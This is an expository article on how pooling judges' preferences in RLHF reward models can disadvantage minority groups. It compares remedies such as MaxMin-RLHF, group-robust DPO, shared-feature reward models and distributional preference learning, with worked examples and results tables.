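In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), judges compare pairs of answers, and developers use the results to fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score r. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a judge preferring A to B depends on the difference between the scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

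The loss on a comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's choice. Developers minimise the average loss over all comparisons from all judges. They then train the language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

Suppose 80% of judges prefer answer A and 20% prefer B. If d is the gap r(A) − r(B), the average loss is:

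$$-0.8 \log \sigma(d) - 0.2 \log \sigma(-d)$$

This is lowest when σ(d) is 0.8, which means that d is ln 4, or about 1.39. A language model that only maximises reward will therefore give everyone A. If the original model gave both answers equally often, a penalty of strength λ makes the odds of A 4^(1/λ) to 1. These odds are 4 to 1 when λ is 1, and about a million to 1 when λ is 0.1.

The reward model already predicts the votes perfectly, so the gap would change with a different choice of judges, but not with a larger reward model, more comparisons or a better optimiser. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooled labels from unrepresentative contractors reflect an implicit rule for combining preferences rather than society's preferences. If half the contractors preferred B, the gap would be zero, whatever the users wanted.

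*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) lists methods that follow two different approaches. The modelling remedy represents the differences between people, through several reward models or through a reward that depends on the person or context. The objective remedy maximises the satisfaction of the worst-off group. If a person's satisfaction is 1 when they get the answer they prefer and 0 otherwise, the options in the example are:

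| Behaviour of the language model | Majority | Minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets A | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Everyone gets A or B with equal probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Each person gets the answer their group prefers | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the language model can't tell the groups apart, the second row shows the best it can do for the worst-off group, which lowers the average by 0.3. The third row is better for both the worst-off group and the average, but it requires information about who is asking.

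### Using information about the user

Chatbots with user accounts often have such information. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train a single policy that takes a user's groups into account. They measure its distortion, which is the average satisfaction a group would get from its best fixed mix of answers divided by the average satisfaction it actually gets, so higher distortion is worse.

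The groups may overlap, so ten groups could produce up to 1,024 combinations. Training a separate policy for each combination would leave little data for many of them. With the new method, the number of comparisons needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups. It is still inversely proportional to the smallest group's share, so if that share were one tenth as large, the method would need about ten times as many comparisons in total.

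In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst group's distortion averaged 1.08, which means it got roughly 93% of its benchmark. With a method that gave everyone the same mix, the distortion was 1.28, or roughly 78% of the benchmark. The other experiment used ratings that a language model generated for six answers to one question, so there is little evidence yet about real chatbot users.

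Brodkey and colleagues also prove that group membership does not improve the worst-case guarantee when membership is unrelated to preferences. When nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer, and the penalty on changing the original model permits that answer, the group's distortion approaches 1. For example, knowing a user's country might help a chatbot answer a question about politics but not decide how long the answer should be.

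In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) add the group to the prompt and also minimise the worst group's loss, using an algorithm much like group DRO. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. One of their proofs uses the fact that, once the prompt identifies the group, the policy that maximises average reward also solves the worst-group problem. Similarly, an image classifier that fits every training example minimises both the average and the worst-group training loss. The worst-group objective can therefore make a difference only when the model or its training falls short of this optimum.

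Ramesh and colleagues first tested the method in simulations with 300 comparisons. When the groups differed only in size, weighting each group by the inverse of its size recovered much of the method's benefit. When the groups were the same size but one was harder to learn, those weights had no effect, while the worst-group objective still helped.

They then trained Gemma-2B, a small language model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Their method improved accuracy for the worst-off country and narrowed the differences in loss between countries. Two countries were behind before preference training began. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, these were Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data. The worst-off group is therefore not necessarily a minority. Ramesh and colleagues expect their method to offer no significant advantage when groups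 are equally large and equally difficult.

### When the worst-off group is small

The best-known worst-group method for RLHF does badly when the worst-off group has few judges. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated an experiment with this method in *SharedRep-RLHF* and found that the minority's results came close to the majority's only when the minority made up at least about 20% of the judges.

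The method comes from Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, and combines both remedies:

1. Assign each judge to whichever of several reward models best predicts their choices.
2. Refit each reward model to the comparisons from its own judges, and repeat both steps until the assignments settle.
3. At each step of training the language model, find the group with the lowest average reward and update the model to raise that group's reward.

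Chakraborty and colleagues motivate it with what they call an impossibility result. If φ* are the parameters of the pooled reward model and φ_u* those of a model for group u alone, then:

$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \ge \frac{\epsilon\,(1 - \eta_u)}{4D}$$

Here η_u is the group's share of the judges, ε measures how much its preferences differ from those of the other groups, and D is a limit on the size of the features. With an 80/20 split, the bound is four times as large for the minority as for the majority. A second theorem uses this distance to derive a minimum loss of reward for the group. One reward model can't be expected to match groups with different preferences, and the bound shows how the mismatch depends on their shares.

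The theorem allows for a single language model that satisfies everyone. In the first experiment, GPT-2 wrote film reviews for simulated judges, 80% of whom preferred positive reviews and 20% short ones. Pooled training produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. A single review could satisfy both groups, just as a single rule can classify every bird in Waterbirds.

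A second experiment measured how often a pooled reward model correctly predicted each group's choices. The table's last column gives the average of the two accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the training judges. All figures are percentages.

| Majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8 | 70.4 | 68.6 |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8 | 48.8 | 64.8 |
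| 6 to 1 | 72.4 | 45.2 | 68.5 |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6 | 42.0 | 68.9 |

When the majority outnumbered the minority 10 to 1, the reward model did worse than guessing on the minority's preferences, but its weighted accuracy was as high as when the groups were equal in size. A developer who tested it on the same mix of judges as in training would not notice the problem.

Chakraborty and colleagues then trained a larger language model, Tulu2-7B, for three pairs of groups. For the group that was the minority in the skewed data, MaxMin-RLHF's answers beat the original model's in 56% to 60% of comparisons, compared with 45% to 46% for pooled training at a ratio of 10 to 1. However, MaxMin-RLHF seems to have learned from equal numbers of judges in each group, and it led pooled training with equal numbers by only 8, 2 and 3 points across the three pairs. The test had 50 prompts, which gives each win rate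 a standard error of about seven points, and GPT-4 both simulated the judges and evaluated the answers. These results are promising, but they don't establish the size of the benefit.

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute MaxMin-RLHF's weakness with small groups to a lack of data. It fits each reward model only to its own group's comparisons, so with 10,000 comparisons in total, the model for a 1% minority learns from 100. Their method learns shared features from all the comparisons, then fits a small set of weights for each group on top, much as last-layer retraining fits a new classifier to existing features.

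They tested it on film reviews and on school mathematics problems. The mathematics majority preferred short answers and the minority preferred step-by-step explanations, though both cared about correctness. The table gives the minority's average score, where higher is better:

| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin / shared features | Mathematics, MaxMin / shared features |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 / 0.687 | 0.239 / 0.310 |
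| 5% | 0.628 / 0.690 | 0.137 / 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 / 0.706 | 0.194 / 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | 0.317 / 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 / 0.725 | 0.296 / 0.270 |
| True rewards given | 0.808 | 0.415 |

Shared features helped most when the minority was small. On mathematics, separate reward models did better when the minority was 15% or more, perhaps because sharing features is restrictive once a group has enough data of its own. The crossover point is uncertain because MaxMin-RLHF scored lower with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority, which suggests that results vary considerably between training runs.

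Inferring the groups can also make training longer. In the experiments of *BA-DPO* (2026), a method that inferred them while training the language model took five times as many steps as any other method. The paper is about biases that annotators share, and comparing groups can't reveal a bias that is equally strong in all of them.

### Winning votes and satisfying people

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, show that pooled training may not maximise even average satisfaction. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judge's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the judge's income.

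In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Suppose leaving this information out raises satisfaction by 0.1 for 80% of users and lowers it by 0.9 for the other 20%. Average satisfaction falls by 0.1, but 80% of users would vote to leave the information out.

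Inconsistent judges can make this problem smaller, because their votes reveal more about how strongly they feel. Suppose each judge chooses A over B with probability σ(β × difference in satisfaction), so that a judge who barely cares chooses almost at random. When β is 1, leaving out the grants wins only 47.8% of the votes, and the pooled reward is higher for including them. When β is 10, judges are more consistent, leaving out the grants wins 58.5% of the votes, and the pooled reward is higher for leaving them out.

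Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove that when each judge makes one comparison, some loss of average satisfaction is unavoidable in the worst case. No method that treats everyone alike can guarantee a distortion below:

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

This is about 1.1 when β is 1 and 5 when β is 10, where the guarantee is a fifth of the achievable average. Nash learning from human feedback, which optimises for a mix of answers that no other mix beats in direct comparisons, reaches this limit. For large β, RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad, and it can grow exponentially with β when the language model must stay close to its original behaviour. Changing the objective can therefore improve the guarantee without any information about who is asking. But these are worst cases, and the loss on ordinary questions may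 be much smaller.

*MixDPO* (2026) represents the strength of preferences as a distribution. The paper reports that this preserves subgroup preferences better while keeping overall performance competitive.

The majority doesn't always win under pooled training either. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, if judges compare random pairs, the pooled reward ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule based on how often each answer beats the others. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds the same for DPO. Suppose 60% of judges rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons against each of the others. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so it gets the highest reward even though most judges prefer A. If C were removed, A would get the highest reward. Which answers developers choose to compare can therefore matter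 as much as the groups' shares.

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that outputs a range of scores for each answer. They tested it on a dataset in which some judges had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, but the data didn't record which criterion each judge had used. The answers explained 53% of the estimated variation in scores on this mixed data, compared with 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone, so the model had detected the disagreement.

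They also ranked answers by the bottom of the range, which penalises an answer that is good by one standard and terrible by the other. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, an ordinary pooled reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. This ranking lowered the rate to 13.4% in the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. It is a form of the objective remedy that needs no group labels, but it can't identify which people disagree.

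*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes an argument that choices between two answers can be too ambiguous to distinguish unlabelled groups, and that a third response option might help. MaxMin-RLHF avoids part of this difficulty because its data identify which comparisons came from the same judge.

### Limits of the comparison with image classification

A larger image classifier can become more accurate on every group, because the bird is visible and the labels agree about what it is. But if two groups of people want opposite answers to the same prompt, a larger language model can't satisfy both unless the prompt or the user's account contains some clue about the person. Better features help only if they capture such a clue or help the model find an answer that both groups like, as with the short, positive film reviews.

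Deciding which group is worst off is harder with preferences than with classification errors. Errors are counted the same way in every group, but comparisons determine a reward only up to an added constant. Suppose the majority's rewards for A and B are 2 and 0, and the minority's are 0 and 2. Maximising the lower group's average reward gives each answer half the time. Adding 2 to both of the majority's rewards leaves every predicted comparison unchanged, but now the minority's average reward is never higher than the majority's, so the same rule always gives B. MaxMin-RLHF therefore needs a justified common scale for its reward models, which the comparisons alone can't provide.

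Ramesh and colleagues avoid this problem by minimising the worst group's loss, which depends only on differences between rewards. But the loss also depends on how much a group's members agree. If a group splits evenly over two answers, its loss can't fall below ln 2, or about 0.69, while a group that agrees 95% of the time can reach 0.20. The algorithm may then keep adding weight to the divided group even when there is nothing left to learn about it. Subtracting each group's lowest achievable loss would help, as it does for image groups of unequal difficulty.

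None of these corrections can show that the worst-off group *should* decide the answer. Giving priority to the low-income students seems right because they need the information badly and the others lose little. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous. *Position* (2026) argues for fixed minimum standards that would rule out many actual human preferences. Under that view, developers would have to decide which preferences are acceptable before asking who is least satisfied.
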